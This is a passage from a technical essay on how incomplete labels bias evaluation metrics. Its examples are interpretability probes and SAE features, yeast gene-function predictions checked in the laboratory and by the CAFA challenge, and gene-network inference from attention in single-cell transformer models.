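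In the extra labels test, F1 and correlation fell for at least about 99% of units in every setting, and precision did not fall for any unit.

### A strength with sparse labels, a weakness with narrow names

Randomly deleting labels imitates a database with gaps, but the missing labels test uses it to represent a concept that is too narrow for the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this use on 400 units for broad image categories by replacing each category with its largest real subcategory. F1 fell for 92% of the units, compared with 97% after random deletion. Recall fell for 44% in both cases. The metrics therefore respond almost identically to missing labels and to a concept that is too narrow.

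A metric that stays the same when labels disappear is robust to an incomplete database. For the same reason, it scores a beta-barrel feature as highly for "TonB-dependent receptor" as for "beta barrel". Lift, which was not among the 18 metrics, has this property too.

This problem arises in practice with SAEs because their features often differ in breadth. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small SAE becomes several specific ones in a larger SAE. For a narrow concept, the broad feature and the specific ones could score equally on recall alone.

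Recall, lift and AUROC are easiest to justify when a database is known to be very incomplete and its labels are close to a random sample. At a completeness of 0.1, a perfect detector of a rare concept has a recall of 1.0 and an AUROC near 1.0, but an F1 of 0.18 and a correlation of about 0.32 (the square root of completeness). The low F1 and correlation would mostly reflect the database's missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this argument for one kind of study, in which researchers generate images of a concept and treat all ordinary images as negatives. Some ordinary images also contain the concept, so labels are missing by design. They call failing the missing labels test "desirable" in that situation, but still advise against relying only on metrics that fail it.

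F1 and correlation are the better choice when labels are nearly complete and the aim is to find the right name for a unit. In a second experiment, the team used units with known functions and measured how well each metric ranked correct names above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88, F1 0.81, recall 0.80, AUROC 0.76 and precision 0.67. Correlation probably did best because it uses the strength of each activation and needs no threshold. Cosine similarity scored 0.87, but adding 1 to every activation nearly destroyed its ability to pick the right name, even though this doesn't change what a unit detects.

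Missing labels can only make measured precision too low, and checking it requires labels only for the items the unit flags. On its own, however, precision favours names that are too general, such as "animal" for the pet neuron.

Recall and precision are more informative together than either is alone, and they can come from different sources. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall on generated examples, which are known positives, and precision by having people check the flagged items. This way, an item isn't counted as a negative just because it lacks a label.

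### Evidence that separates the two explanations

A second label source can settle the question if it distinguishes the named concept from the wider one. DSSP does this for helices, so the Boltz-1 audit could show that most of the helix probe's apparent false positives were real helices. A database that recorded only "beta barrel" wouldn't settle it for TonB-dependent receptors, because its labels would be consistent with both explanations.

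The second source should also be reasonably independent. Reviewers of the InterPLM preprint on PREreview asked why B2GFH1, the protein with the apparently missing Nudix label, had no annotation. They suggested searching for similar proteins with BLAST, a sequence-search program, and checking the automatic annotations in TrEMBL. If these checks also find the motif, the case for a missing label is stronger, but the feature then adds little beyond what simpler methods could provide.

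Labels for a sibling concept can supply the negatives that a sparse database lacks. If a protein is labeled as a member of a different barrel family and cannot belong to both, it is a real negative for "TonB-dependent receptor". In the example with 270 flagged proteins, finding sibling labels on most of the 180 would show that the feature is broader than the concept. Finding none would be weaker evidence for missing labels, because the sibling labels may be incomplete too.

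A missing label is easier to tell from a broad feature in bird photographs, because every image has a species label. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes an SAE feature that fires very often on gulls. It also fires on terns and kittiwakes, on 53.3% of horned puffins, 40% of white pelicans and 10% of red-breasted mergansers. Missing gull labels cannot explain this, because the other birds are labelled as other species. The falling percentages also suggest that the feature responds to a general seabird appearance and has no sharp boundary that would match a single name.

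If no such labels exist, experts can check a random sample of the unlabelled items that the feature flags. They need to judge whether each item fits the narrow concept ("is this a TonB-dependent receptor?"), not just whether it resembles the labelled examples, because it would resemble them whether its label is missing or the feature is broader than the concept.

A small sample can be enough even if the checkers make mistakes. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that crowd workers labelling images were wrong about 13% of the time. At that error rate, checking 30 of the 180 proteins would give about 26 positive answers if labels were missing and about 4 if the feature were broader than the concept.

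The same error rate is much more damaging when people label a random sample of all inputs. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, single raters would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 of the others. Correlation has this drawback because it depends on every input. The researchers estimated that labelling a full data set for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600. They cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30 by choosing informative inputs and correcting for that choice, and combined several ratings per image to reduce the effect of mistakes.

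Changing the input is another way to test a feature's breadth. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute or object, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. If the sports-ball feature still fires after the ball is removed from a tennis scene, it is detecting the scene. In one type of SAE trained on bird images, agreement with the labels rose with size up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Better agreement with the labels therefore did not mean the features had become more specific to the attribute.

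Painting a plain bird's back orange would activate both a feature for orange upperparts and a feature for orange anywhere. Painting only its underside orange would distinguish them, because only the broader feature would activate. The edits also need checking. People rejected 36% of the 2,504 object-removal pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object remained.

Predictions about proteins are harder to check than predictions about photographs. An expert often cannot tell from a sequence whether an unstudied protein has a particular function, and a second database may have no entry for it. In that case, someone has to test the prediction in a laboratory.

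## Gene function prediction: unlabelled predictions tested in the laboratory and by time

Biologists who predict gene functions encountered missing labels years before anyone probed a protein model. Their labels come from the Gene Ontology (GO), a structured vocabulary of functions that curators attach to genes and proteins. *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors* (2024) reports that GO describes more than 50,000 functions, and that only a few of the more than 250 million protein sequences in UniProt have experimental annotations.

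Gene function predictors are not probes, but researchers usually apply closed-world scoring to them too. In this field, though, biologists can check unannotated predictions, and they have tried both deleting the gene and observing the cell, and waiting for another laboratory to study the gene.

### Three methods and 106 yeast genes

A team at Princeton tested predictions about yeast mitochondria, the structures that produce most of a cell's energy. Two accounts of the work appeared in 2009: Huttenhower's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Large Genomic Data Collections*, and a paper by Hibbs, Myers and colleagues, *Directing Experimental Biology*.

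In April 2007, GO listed 106 yeast genes under "mitochondrion organization and biogenesis", which covers how cells build mitochondria and pass them on to daughter cells. The team ranked the other genes with three published methods. bioPIXIE combines many kinds of genomic data, while MEFIT and SPELL use only measurements of gene activity under about 2,500 conditions. MEFIT learns from GO labels which patterns of activity indicate a shared function. SPELL searches for genes whose activity resembles that of the 106. For the conventional score, the team treated 4,824 genes with other annotations as negatives.

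The researchers took each method's 20 highest-ranked genes with no known function and its 20 highest-ranked genes with a known function elsewhere in the cell. They added more genes from a combined ranking, then grew yeast strains that each lacked one of the selected genes.

Yeast can survive without working mitochondria if it has sugar to ferment. Even ordinary yeast sometimes produces cells without working mitochondria, at a rate of about 23% in this experiment. A dye stained cells with working mitochondria red and left the others white. A gene counted as positive if deleting it changed the share of white cells by at least 20% and the change was statistically significant, or if the strain without it could grow only by fermenting.

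### Half of the unlabelled predictions passed

The team tested 241 genes, of which 48 were controls with earlier evidence of a mitochondrial role and 193 were new predictions. Huttenhower reports that 99 of the 193 (51%) passed. Hibbs and colleagues count 100, and also report the two rounds of testing separately. Before the second round, the team retrained the methods with the genes confirmed in the first.

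| Genes tested | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, with published evidence but no GO label | 42 | 40 (95%) |
| New predictions, first round | 141 | 83 (59%) |
| New predictions, second round | 52 | 17 (33%) |
| Chosen at random | 48 | 12 (25%) |

A quarter of the randomly chosen genes in the last row passed, which complicates the result because it is unlikely that a quarter of all yeast genes help to maintain mitochondria. Some deletions probably affect mitochondria only indirectly. One of the 12 random genes, *HTA1*, codes for a protein that packages DNA, and deleting it disturbs the regulation of carbon metabolism.

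A cautious estimate would assume that all 12 were side effects, and that wrong predictions pass at the same rate of 25%. If a share *s* of the new predictions is right and the test never misses a real case, then

$$0.52 = s + 0.25\,(1 - s)$$

which gives *s* = 0.36. The baseline rests on only 48 genes, so it could plausibly be as high as 39%, and *s* would then be 0.21. But the estimate is too low if some of the random genes really do have a mitochondrial role. Where the location of the protein was known, 72% of the predictions that passed were in mitochondria or in the actin skeleton that moves them, compared with 36% of the random genes that passed. This suggests that more of the predictions were real.

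The search also found 135 genes with published evidence for the process but no GO label for it. Curators had often recorded the evidence under a term that GO's hierarchy did not connect to this process, such as one for proteins embedded in the mitochondrial membrane. The label was 44% complete if we count only these genes and the original 106, and 31% complete if we add the 99 laboratory confirmations. If the missing labels had been missing uniformly, a perfect predictor would have had an F1 of only 0.48.

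### Methods underestimated by different amounts

From the GO labels alone, Huttenhower expected 5 to 25% of the tested genes to be true positives, a range set by the average precision of the three methods. The observed 51% is two to ten times as high. Part of this difference arises because average precision covers the whole ranking, while the team tested genes near the top, where precision is normally higher. A more direct comparison is between scores for the same predictions before and after adding the new labels. At 50% recall, precision was about 40% higher on average with the new labels.

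Even that comparison favours the three methods somewhat. The laboratory looked for new positives mainly among genes that the methods had ranked highly, so a mitochondrial gene that all three missed would probably remain unlabelled and not count against their recall. A fourth method with different predictions would not have had this benefit.

The new labels also changed how the methods compared. bioPIXIE had ranked *ARP2* and *ARP3* highly, and GO already listed both, which raised its original score. MEFIT and SPELL had ranked *YMR157C* and *YMR098C* highly. Neither gene had the label, but both passed the laboratory test. With the enlarged labels, the three methods were about equally accurate. Huttenhower calls the change in relative performance dramatic, even between the two methods that used the same data, and concludes that missing labels lower some methods' scores more than others'. The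 thesis plots the methods' separate scores as curves but gives no number for how much each was underestimated.

One of Huttenhower's measures was the area under the precision-recall curve. Uniformly missing labels would, on average, have left the methods' ranking on that measure unchanged, so the changed comparison suggests that the labels were not missing uniformly. Overfitting, which Huttenhower also warns about, is another possible cause. The first evaluation scored the methods on the same GO labels they had learned from, so a method that had fitted those 106 genes too closely would have looked better before the laboratory tests than after them.

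### Freezing predictions and waiting for annotations

Laboratory tests on this scale take months of work, and this one covered only one process in one organism. The Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA), a challenge open to any research group, relies instead on experiments that laboratories are already doing. Radivojac, Clark and colleagues (2013) describe the first round in *A large-scale evaluation of computational protein function prediction*.

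The organisers released 48,298 proteins that had no experimentally validated annotation. Thirty teams had four months to submit predictions from 54 methods. After the deadline nobody could change a prediction, and the organisers waited 11 months for new annotations to accumulate. By then 866 of the proteins (1.8%) had at least one new annotation, and the organisers scored the methods on those proteins.

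This design is called a temporal holdout. Its main advantage is that no method can have trained on the test labels, because they did not exist when the teams made their predictions. It also deals with the most obvious missing labels by leaving the 47,432 proteins that had gained no annotation out of the score, so a prediction for one of them counted as neither right nor wrong.

Missing labels remain a problem within the 866. Suppose a method predicts that a protein is a kinase and also helps to repair DNA, and a laboratory later shows that it is a kinase. If nobody has tested the DNA repair role, CAFA counts that prediction as a false positive. This probably happens often. For molecular function, the part of GO that covers biochemical activities, 79% of the scored proteins had only one most-specific term. Yet many proteins do more than one thing. Among all experimentally annotated proteins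 in Swiss-Prot, 30% have several such terms for molecular function and 60% for biological process.

An annotation can also be correct but vague. Of the proteins scored for molecular function, 38% had "protein binding" as their most specific term. A method that correctly predicted a more specific function for one of these proteins would have scored lower on precision. The organisers left these proteins out of their main analysis for molecular function, but Radivojac and colleagues acknowledge that their metric penalises specific predictions in general.

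That metric was the maximum F1 over all thresholds. The ten best methods scored at least 0.47 for molecular function and 0.30 for biological process, compared with 0.38 and 0.26 for BLAST, which copies the annotations of similar sequences. The organisers concluded that the tools were useful but needed considerable improvement. They were probably right, though some of the gap between 0.47 and 1 came from correct predictions that no experiment had yet confirmed.

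Christophe Dessimoz, Nives Škunca and Paul Thomas raised this objection in a 2013 comment on CAFA. They argued that a missing annotation should be read as unknown (the open-world assumption), whereas CAFA's scoring treated it as meaning that the protein lacks the function (the closed-world assumption). If they are right, CAFA can measure how many of the new annotations a method found, but it gives only a lower bound on precision. A tighter estimate requires proteins known to lack a function, and databases of such proteins are small.

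The second round of CAFA extended the test to proteins that already had some annotations. GO has three parts, covering molecular functions, biological processes and locations in the cell. According to *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods shows an improvement*, a "limited-knowledge" protein had experimental annotations in one or two of these parts when predictions closed, and the organisers scored it only on a part where it had none. This tests whether a method can use one kind of annotation to predict another, but it doesn't correct for functions that are still unrecorded when scoring begins.

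### Jiang's case that large evaluations are reliable

Jiang and colleagues studied how much scores change as annotations accumulate. They found that new annotations can raise or lower F1, depending on the method, the metric and the part of GO.

Their simulations illustrate this with 50 old and 50 new annotations. If a method makes 75 predictions and 30 of them match the old annotations, its measured precision is 0.40, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.48. The effect of adding the new annotations depends on how many of them the method had already predicted.

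| Recall on the new annotations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before they are added* | *0.40* | *0.60* | *0.48* |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 (same as on the old ones) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 (half as high) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

When recall is the same on old and new annotations, F1 rises by 43%. When recall on the new ones is half as high, F1 rises by only 7%, because the old labels made precision look too low and recall look too high, and these errors nearly cancel. The last row does not meet the half-F1 condition, so the original score was too high.

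Jiang and colleagues also worked with real annotations. They made predictions, scored them, and scored them again after more experimental results became available. They concluded that incomplete annotations can change scores significantly, but that current large evaluations are meaningful and "almost surprisingly reliable".

The result does not hold for every metric. The team also simulated semantic distance, which measures the information in the true terms a method missed and in the wrong terms it predicted. Halving recall on the new annotations made the change in F1 minimal but had much less effect on the change in semantic distance.

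Measured precision can also be far off even when F1 is stable. In the row with halved recall, F1 barely changes, but precision rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The old labels would therefore have understated precision by a third, and precision is what a laboratory mainly needs to know when deciding whether to test a method's predictions.

### Is recall on new annotations really lower?

Jiang's conclusion depends on methods doing worse on new annotations than on old ones. Kahanda, Funk and colleagues (2015) offer some evidence on this in *A close look at protein function prediction evaluation protocols*. They trained three kinds of method on yeast and human annotations from 2009 or earlier and tested them on later annotations. They compared the results with cross-validation, which mixes old and new annotations and holds out a random fifth of the proteins.

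Scores were usually much lower on the later annotations than in cross-validation. For the molecular functions of human proteins, a set of support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) had an F1 of 0.55 in cross-validation. A simpler method, which assigns a protein the functions of the proteins it is linked to, scored 0.41. Both scored 0.20 at predicting new functions for proteins that already had annotations.

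The ranking of methods could also change for previously unannotated proteins. For molecular function in yeast, the same two methods scored almost equally in cross-validation, at 0.53 and 0.54. On proteins with no annotations before 2010, they scored 0.25 and 0.37.

Kahanda and colleagues attribute much of the drop to changes in what curators annotate. They suggest that a protein's first annotations tend to be general or easy to establish by experiment, and that more specific ones follow. If so, the later annotations are harder to predict, as Jiang assumes in the simulation.

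Sparse labels also contribute to the lower scores on already annotated proteins, so the scores do not show how much harder it is to find new functions for them. Only functions added after 2009 counted as correct in this test. That left fewer correct answers per protein, which lowers precision even if a method finds new functions as well as old ones. Separating the two causes would require comparing recall on the old and new annotations at a fixed threshold.

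### Why the laboratory and the database gave different answers

Huttenhower found that missing labels seriously distorted the scores, while Jiang and colleagues found that large evaluations were reliable. The most important difference is how they obtained the new labels.

The Princeton team tested mainly genes that its methods had ranked highly, so almost every new laboratory label confirmed a prediction. This resembles the table's row with a recall of 0.90. In Jiang's data, the new labels came from whatever experiments laboratories had chosen to do, and a method had predicted only some of those labels, which is closer to the row with a recall of 0.30. The same incomplete database can therefore produce a large correction in the first kind of study and a small one in the second.

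The studies also added different numbers of labels. The yeast work added 2.2 new genes for each one already linked to a single process, whereas Jiang's simulations added at most one new label for each existing one. A CAFA score also averages over hundreds of proteins and many functions, so an error that favours one method for mitochondria may be cancelled by an error elsewhere. The scores for Huttenhower's three methods were not averaged in this way.

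The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The yeast study checked unlabelled predictions directly, so it is the better guide to whether they are worth believing. Jiang's study better indicates how much a broad F1 will change over the next few years of annotation. But it compares one incomplete set of labels with a slightly more complete one, so a stable score could still be far from the score against complete labels. The Boltz-1 audit, like the yeast study, checked the unlabelled predictions directly.

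### Checking a whole genome at once

Researchers can detect some missing and false annotations without experimenting on individual proteins. Tawfiq, Kulmanov and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations*, ask whether the functions assigned to all of a genome's proteins could coexist in a living organism.

They use "completeness" to mean that the functions essential for life are present, which differs from the share of true instances that carry a label. Their core list for bacteria has 22 functions, including DNA replication, translation and cell division. If none of a bacterium's proteins is annotated with DNA replication, an annotation must be missing, because the bacterium could not reproduce without copying its DNA.

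To measure coherence, their second criterion, they extracted 5,038 pairs from GO in which one function has another as a necessary part, and calculated the share of these requirements that a genome's annotations satisfy. The third criterion, consistency, is whether a genome's annotations avoid functions that exclude each other. No organism carries out both photosynthesis and neuron development, so if a genome has both annotations, at least one of them is wrong.

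Tawfiq and colleagues applied the criteria to curated annotations of six model organisms and to predictions from seven methods. The curated annotations largely satisfied them. Most violations arose because curators had annotated proteins of disease-causing microbes with host functions, such as wound healing. The computational predictions failed on all three criteria, and no method produced a set of annotations that could describe a viable organism.

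This is useful evidence that not every unlabelled prediction is a discovery, because an impossible combination of functions is an error even if the database contains no negative labels. But the test is a poor measure of how many labels are missing, because a single annotated protein satisfies the requirement for DNA replication. If ten proteins take part in replication and only one is labelled, the genome still counts as complete by this definition, even though nine labels are missing.

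### Well-studied genes collect more labels

A gene gets a label only if somebody has chosen to study it. According to Kahanda and colleagues, biologists tend to study proteins that are already characterised. A known role gives a laboratory a reason to investigate further, and often the tools to do so. Labels therefore accumulate unevenly. Jiang and colleagues found that 21 proteins each gained more than 100 terms for biological processes between January 2011 and January 2014. These counts include the broader terms that each new term implies, so they overstate the number of separate discoveries.

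The same preferences determine which proteins appear in a temporal holdout. Kahanda and colleagues note that 285 of the 866 proteins in the first CAFA round were human and only five were from yeast. Most of the bacterial proteins came from one laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Methods scored higher on biological processes in bacteria than in more complex organisms. Radivojac and colleagues attribute this to the reliable experimental data for *E. coli*. The difference in scores may therefore reflect the quality of the labels as well as the difficulty of the predictions.

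Even in a well-studied organism, annotations are more complete for some topics than others. Huttenhower expects most yeast processes to have gaps like the one for mitochondria, except intensively studied ones such as transcription. A difference between a method's F1 scores for transcription and mitochondria would then partly reflect how much biologists had studied each.

Curators' labels also tend to cover the clearest cases. In the yeast experiment, most of the genes with earlier evidence had a severe effect when deleted, leaving the strain unable to live without fermentation. Most of the newly confirmed genes had a milder effect, changing how often daughter cells lacked working mitochondria. Large screens detect the severe effect more easily, so genes with subtle roles were less likely to be labelled.

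A well-studied gene may still have undiscovered functions. When Hibbs and colleagues wrote, about three quarters of yeast genes had at least one known role. Among the predictions they tested, 40 of 75 genes with a known role elsewhere passed (53%), almost the same rate as genes with no known function (60 of 118, or 51%). It is therefore unsafe to treat a gene as a negative because it is annotated for something else, particularly if a good method ranks it highly. The study's standard evaluation treated 4,824 genes as negatives on that basis.

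Uneven labelling also creates a shortcut for predictors. Many methods use a network that links genes with related behaviour, and some genes have far more links than others. A gene with many links may have many functions, or researchers may have studied it more. Kahanda and colleagues built a crude classifier that ignored the function in question and ranked genes only by their number of links. It tended to do well on the same functions as the real methods. This correlation was strongest in cross-validation, weaker for newly annotated proteins, and weakest for new functions of already annotated proteins, where it was in some cases absent or negative. Testing on later annotations therefore makes the shortcut less useful, but does not fully remove it for proteins getting their first label.

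## Gene networks read from single-cell models, where missing labels may not explain low scores

In the yeast study, missing labels made good predictions look wrong. Because almost every database is incomplete, researchers can also blame missing labels for a weak method's low scores. That explanation can be tested for models of gene activity in single cells, because researchers have scored simple baselines on the same labels.

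Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes. A gene regulatory network links each factor to the genes it regulates. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on the gene activity of about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. When such a model processes one gene, its attention weights set how much information it takes from each of the other genes. These weights give a number for every pair of genes, and researchers often treat a high number as a regulatory link.

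A high weight might only reflect co-expression, meaning that two genes' activity rises and falls together. Two targets of the same factor are often co-expressed even though neither regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared attention with co-expression and with simpler baselines.

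### 51 recorded links among 3.7 million pairs

The labels usually come from TRRUST and DoRothEA, two databases of known links between transcription factors and their target genes. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) points out that such references lack many true links that nobody has tested or reported. Kendiukhov also accepts that the two databases contain only a fraction of the real links.

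In one test of scGPT on kidney cells, the labels were too sparse for F1 to be informative. The 1,930 genes form about 3.7 million ordered pairs, and TRRUST lists 51 of them. Keeping the 100 strongest targets for each gene gives 193,000 predicted links. Even if the predictions had included all 51 recorded links, F1 would have been 0.0005. When the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000, F1 fell in all nine runs, while the average AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

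AUROC is more useful here because uniformly missing labels barely change it when real links are rare. In K562, a human leukaemia cell line, TRRUST lists 175 links among the 2,000 genes tested, or 0.009% of pairs. Even if TRRUST listed only one in every hundred real links, a true AUROC of 0.900 would be measured as 0.897.

### Knockdown experiments as dense labels

Kendiukhov's main test takes its labels from experiments rather than a database. Biologists reduced the activity of one gene at a time and measured which others changed. In K562 cells, 280 such knockdowns give 559,720 gene pairs, of which 2.8% show a clear change. The labels are dense because every pair has a result, but they can still miss small effects, and a gene that changes may be an indirect target.

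The baselines use three properties of the possible target gene: its average activity, its variance across cells, and its dropout rate (the share of cells in which sequencing detects no activity). None of these properties contains information about which gene was knocked down. The table also includes RPE1, a line of retinal cells.

| Predictor | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
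| Co-expression (rank correlation) | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the target gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Average activity of the target gene | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Dropout rate of the target gene | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| All three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Attention ties with co-expression in K562, and variance alone beats both. Variance probably does well because genes with variable activity tend to respond to many different knockdowns. In RPE1, attention is clearly better than co-expression, but adding it to the gene properties again barely improves the score. Kendiukhov also compared each changed gene in RPE1 with five unchanged genes that had similar properties. Attention then scored 0.568 and co-expression 0.561, so most of attention's advantage came from information about individual genes.

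### Attention does better on TRRUST itself

The study's title describes attention as capturing co-expression, but one of its results doesn't fit that. Against TRRUST in K562, attention scored 0.708 at layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance using brain data, and 0.750 at the best layer, while co-expression scored 0.649. After Kendiukhov controlled for each pair's co-expression, 97% of attention's association with TRRUST remained.

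Much of attention's score seems to reflect which genes have many recorded links, which depends partly on how much biologists have studied them. In a separate K562 analysis, attention scored 0.66 against TRRUST, and it still scored 0.63 after Kendiukhov shuffled the recorded links while keeping the number of links per gene. Removing the part of attention that the gene properties could predict lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the same correction barely changed the score for co-expression (0.63 to 0.62).

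In the supplement, Kendiukhov draws a narrower conclusion than the title suggests: attention does contain regulatory signals, but they are "entirely redundant with gene-level features" and don't help to predict the effects of a knockdown. The knockdown results support this well, but "entirely" is a little too strong for TRRUST, where a small signal remained after the correction.

### Switching off parts of the model

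Kendiukhov also switched off attention heads (parallel units within a layer) in Geneformer to test whether those that best matched TRRUST mattered for predicting knockdowns. Switching off the top 50 of 324 heads lowered the AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, but switching off 50 random heads hardly changed it, so the random control is too inconsistent to show that the selected heads matter less than others.

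Some of the other null results may have a trivial cause. Switching off every head in layer 14, or the feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15, left the AUROC at exactly 0.704, the score for attention at layer 13. All these parts come after that attention in the network, so switching them off could not have changed the score if Kendiukhov measured it at layer 13 throughout. The baselines are therefore the main evidence against a unique regulatory signal.

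### Why missing labels cannot explain a tie

The AUROC relation for uniformly missing labels can be rearranged to show how much of a tool's advantage over chance survives:

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (1 - a)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

Here *a* is the share of real links among the unlabelled pairs. It depends on the labels and not on the tool, so attention and its baseline lose the same proportion of their signal. A real signal therefore stays above zero, and the better tool still scores higher.

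In the K562 data, missing labels could hide only a small difference between attention and co-expression. If the experiments missed some real effects at random, the true difference in AUROC would be 0.001/(1 − *a*). A true AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a measured 0.704 requires 1 − *a* to be at least 0.41. The true difference is therefore at most about 0.0025, apart from sampling error. Missing labels also cannot explain why attention scores lower than variance, because they would have reduced the score for variance too.

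Sampling error matters more when labels are few. With 30 recorded links, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.05, so two tools could tie by chance even if one is better. The knockdown comparison has far more data.

Researchers already use this reasoning when they compare methods on an imperfect reference. *Gene regulatory network inference with popInfer reveals the dynamic regulation* used reference data from whole bone marrow to score networks for a small subset of its cells. The researchers expected to recover only a fraction of the reference links but still considered the methods' relative performance informative. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a related comparison for probes, between a floor (what is predictable without the added evidence) and a ceiling. In Kendiukhov's test, the gene properties provide the floor, and attention does not score above it.

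### When every method scores near chance

Another result in the same study does suggest a problem with the labels. Kendiukhov scored attention, co-expression, mutual information and two dedicated network-inference programs against the databases on brain tissue, and all five had an AUROC between 0.518 and 0.526. Kendiukhov suggests that the evaluation may be limiting the scores, because the databases record links found in other tissues.

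Such links are false labels if they do not operate in the brain, and false labels can lower AUROC far more than missing ones. If only one recorded link in ten is active in the tissue, and the other nine resemble random pairs, a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as about 0.53. A low score shared by every method could therefore come from unsuitable labels or from data that contain too little information. Wang and Chen (2026) write in *AI and computational methods for reconstructing cell-state-specific gene regulatory networks* that gene activity alone cannot distinguish how strongly a cell expresses a transcription factor from how active that factor is.

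The K562 knockdown labels are different, because variance reaches 0.88 on them. They clearly contain a signal that a simple method can detect.

### SAE features with many annotations and few regulatory matches

A model could store regulatory information outside its attention weights. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. For each feature, it tested whether the 20 genes on which the feature was most active shared a function, pathway or other relationship in five databases, including TRRUST.

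Depending on the layer, 45 to 59% of Geneformer's features had at least one statistically significant match, as did 29 to 34% of scGPT's. These rates are possible even if the models lack regulatory knowledge, because genes in the same pathway are often co-expressed. A feature could therefore match a pathway without containing any information about which gene controls which.

To test for regulation directly, Kendiukhov used 100 knockdowns, including 48 of transcription factors listed in TRRUST. Of the 100, 92 changed at least one Geneformer feature. But the top genes of a changed feature matched the factor's recorded targets better than chance for only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%). Kendiukhov had set a goal of 30%.

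The study lists TRRUST's incompleteness as a limitation but attributes the result to the model. Missing labels are a more plausible explanation here than for the attention scores, because this test counts significant matches and loses power when there are fewer labels. Suppose a factor has 100 real targets, TRRUST lists 10 of them at random, and a feature's top 20 genes include five real targets. With complete labels, this match would be highly significant among 10,000 genes. With the TRRUST labels, there is a 58% chance that none of the five is listed, in which case the factor would count as a failure.

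Kendiukhov repeated the test with SAEs trained on several tissues and found matches for 5 of the 48 factors, none of them among the original three. Kendiukhov concluded that the model was the bottleneck. However, this control changes only the SAE's training data, not the model or the TRRUST labels, so it cannot show which of those two is responsible for the low number of matches.

A simple baseline would help show whether missing labels explain the low score. For each knockdown, a researcher could take the genes whose measured activity changed most and test them against TRRUST in the same way. If these genes matched the recorded targets for 20 of the 48 factors, missing labels could not explain why the SAE features matched for only three. If the measured changes also matched for only three, the test would provide little evidence against Geneformer.

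The features without annotations are also hard to interpret. Between 95 and 98.5% of them belong to groups of features that are active together, and these groups include annotated features. Kendiukhov acknowledges that this is weak evidence of biological meaning, because each layer has only 6 to 12 groups, which contain nearly all its features.

A follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), reports that 8 of the 20 features with the most downstream effects in one Geneformer layer had no annotation. Kendiukhov treats this as evidence that studies of only annotated features are biased. Such studies do miss important features, but 8 in 20 (40%) is no more than expected, since 46% of all the features in that analysis lacked an annotation.

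### A different way of reading the same model

A tie with a baseline may also mean researchers are reading the model the wrong way. In *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the single-cell models fixed and trained a small network to predict links from how the model's output for one gene responds to changes in another. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on others, with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. On the single-cell model that gave their best result, their method averaged an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.768, compared with 0.630 for attention.

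Both methods used the same model and the same test labels, so uniformly missing labels cannot explain why attention did worse. Attention therefore leaves some of the model's information about gene links unused, though that information may not be about regulation. The new method's gains came mainly from two of the four kinds of reference network, including STRING, which records associations between proteins and also supplied the training labels. On links from experiments that remove or boost a gene, the new method and attention both scored 0.576. Their scores were also close on networks specific to one cell type.

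### Labels missing where the tool is better

The argument from a tie assumes that the missing labels are a random sample, so it fails if labels are missing precisely where the tool is better than the baseline. Suppose there are 1,000 real links and a database lists 100. Attention and co-expression both have an AUROC of 0.70 on the listed links. On the other 900, attention has an AUROC of 0.90 and co-expression 0.70. The true AUROC is then 0.88 for attention and 0.70 for co-expression, but the measured AUROC is about 0.70 for both because real links are rare.

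This could happen if biologists used co-expression to decide which links to investigate. The database would over-represent links that co-expression detects easily. Kendiukhov checked for this by keeping only the TRRUST links with a known direction (activation or repression), because establishing direction usually requires a more direct experiment. The AUROC for co-expression fell only from 0.764 to 0.736. This small drop is mildly reassuring, but the check used just 33 links, and co-expression may have prompted some of the direct experiments too.

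Testing unlisted pairs on which the two tools disagree would give better evidence. A researcher could sample equal numbers of pairs that only attention ranks highly and pairs that only co-expression ranks highly, matched for the variance and average activity of the target genes. Laboratory tests would then show whether the factor binds near the target gene and whether knocking it down changes the target's activity. If the pairs ranked highly by attention passed much more often, the database would have hidden a real advantage. The knockdown data already test part of this without relying on a database, and they show no such advantage once gene properties are taken into account.

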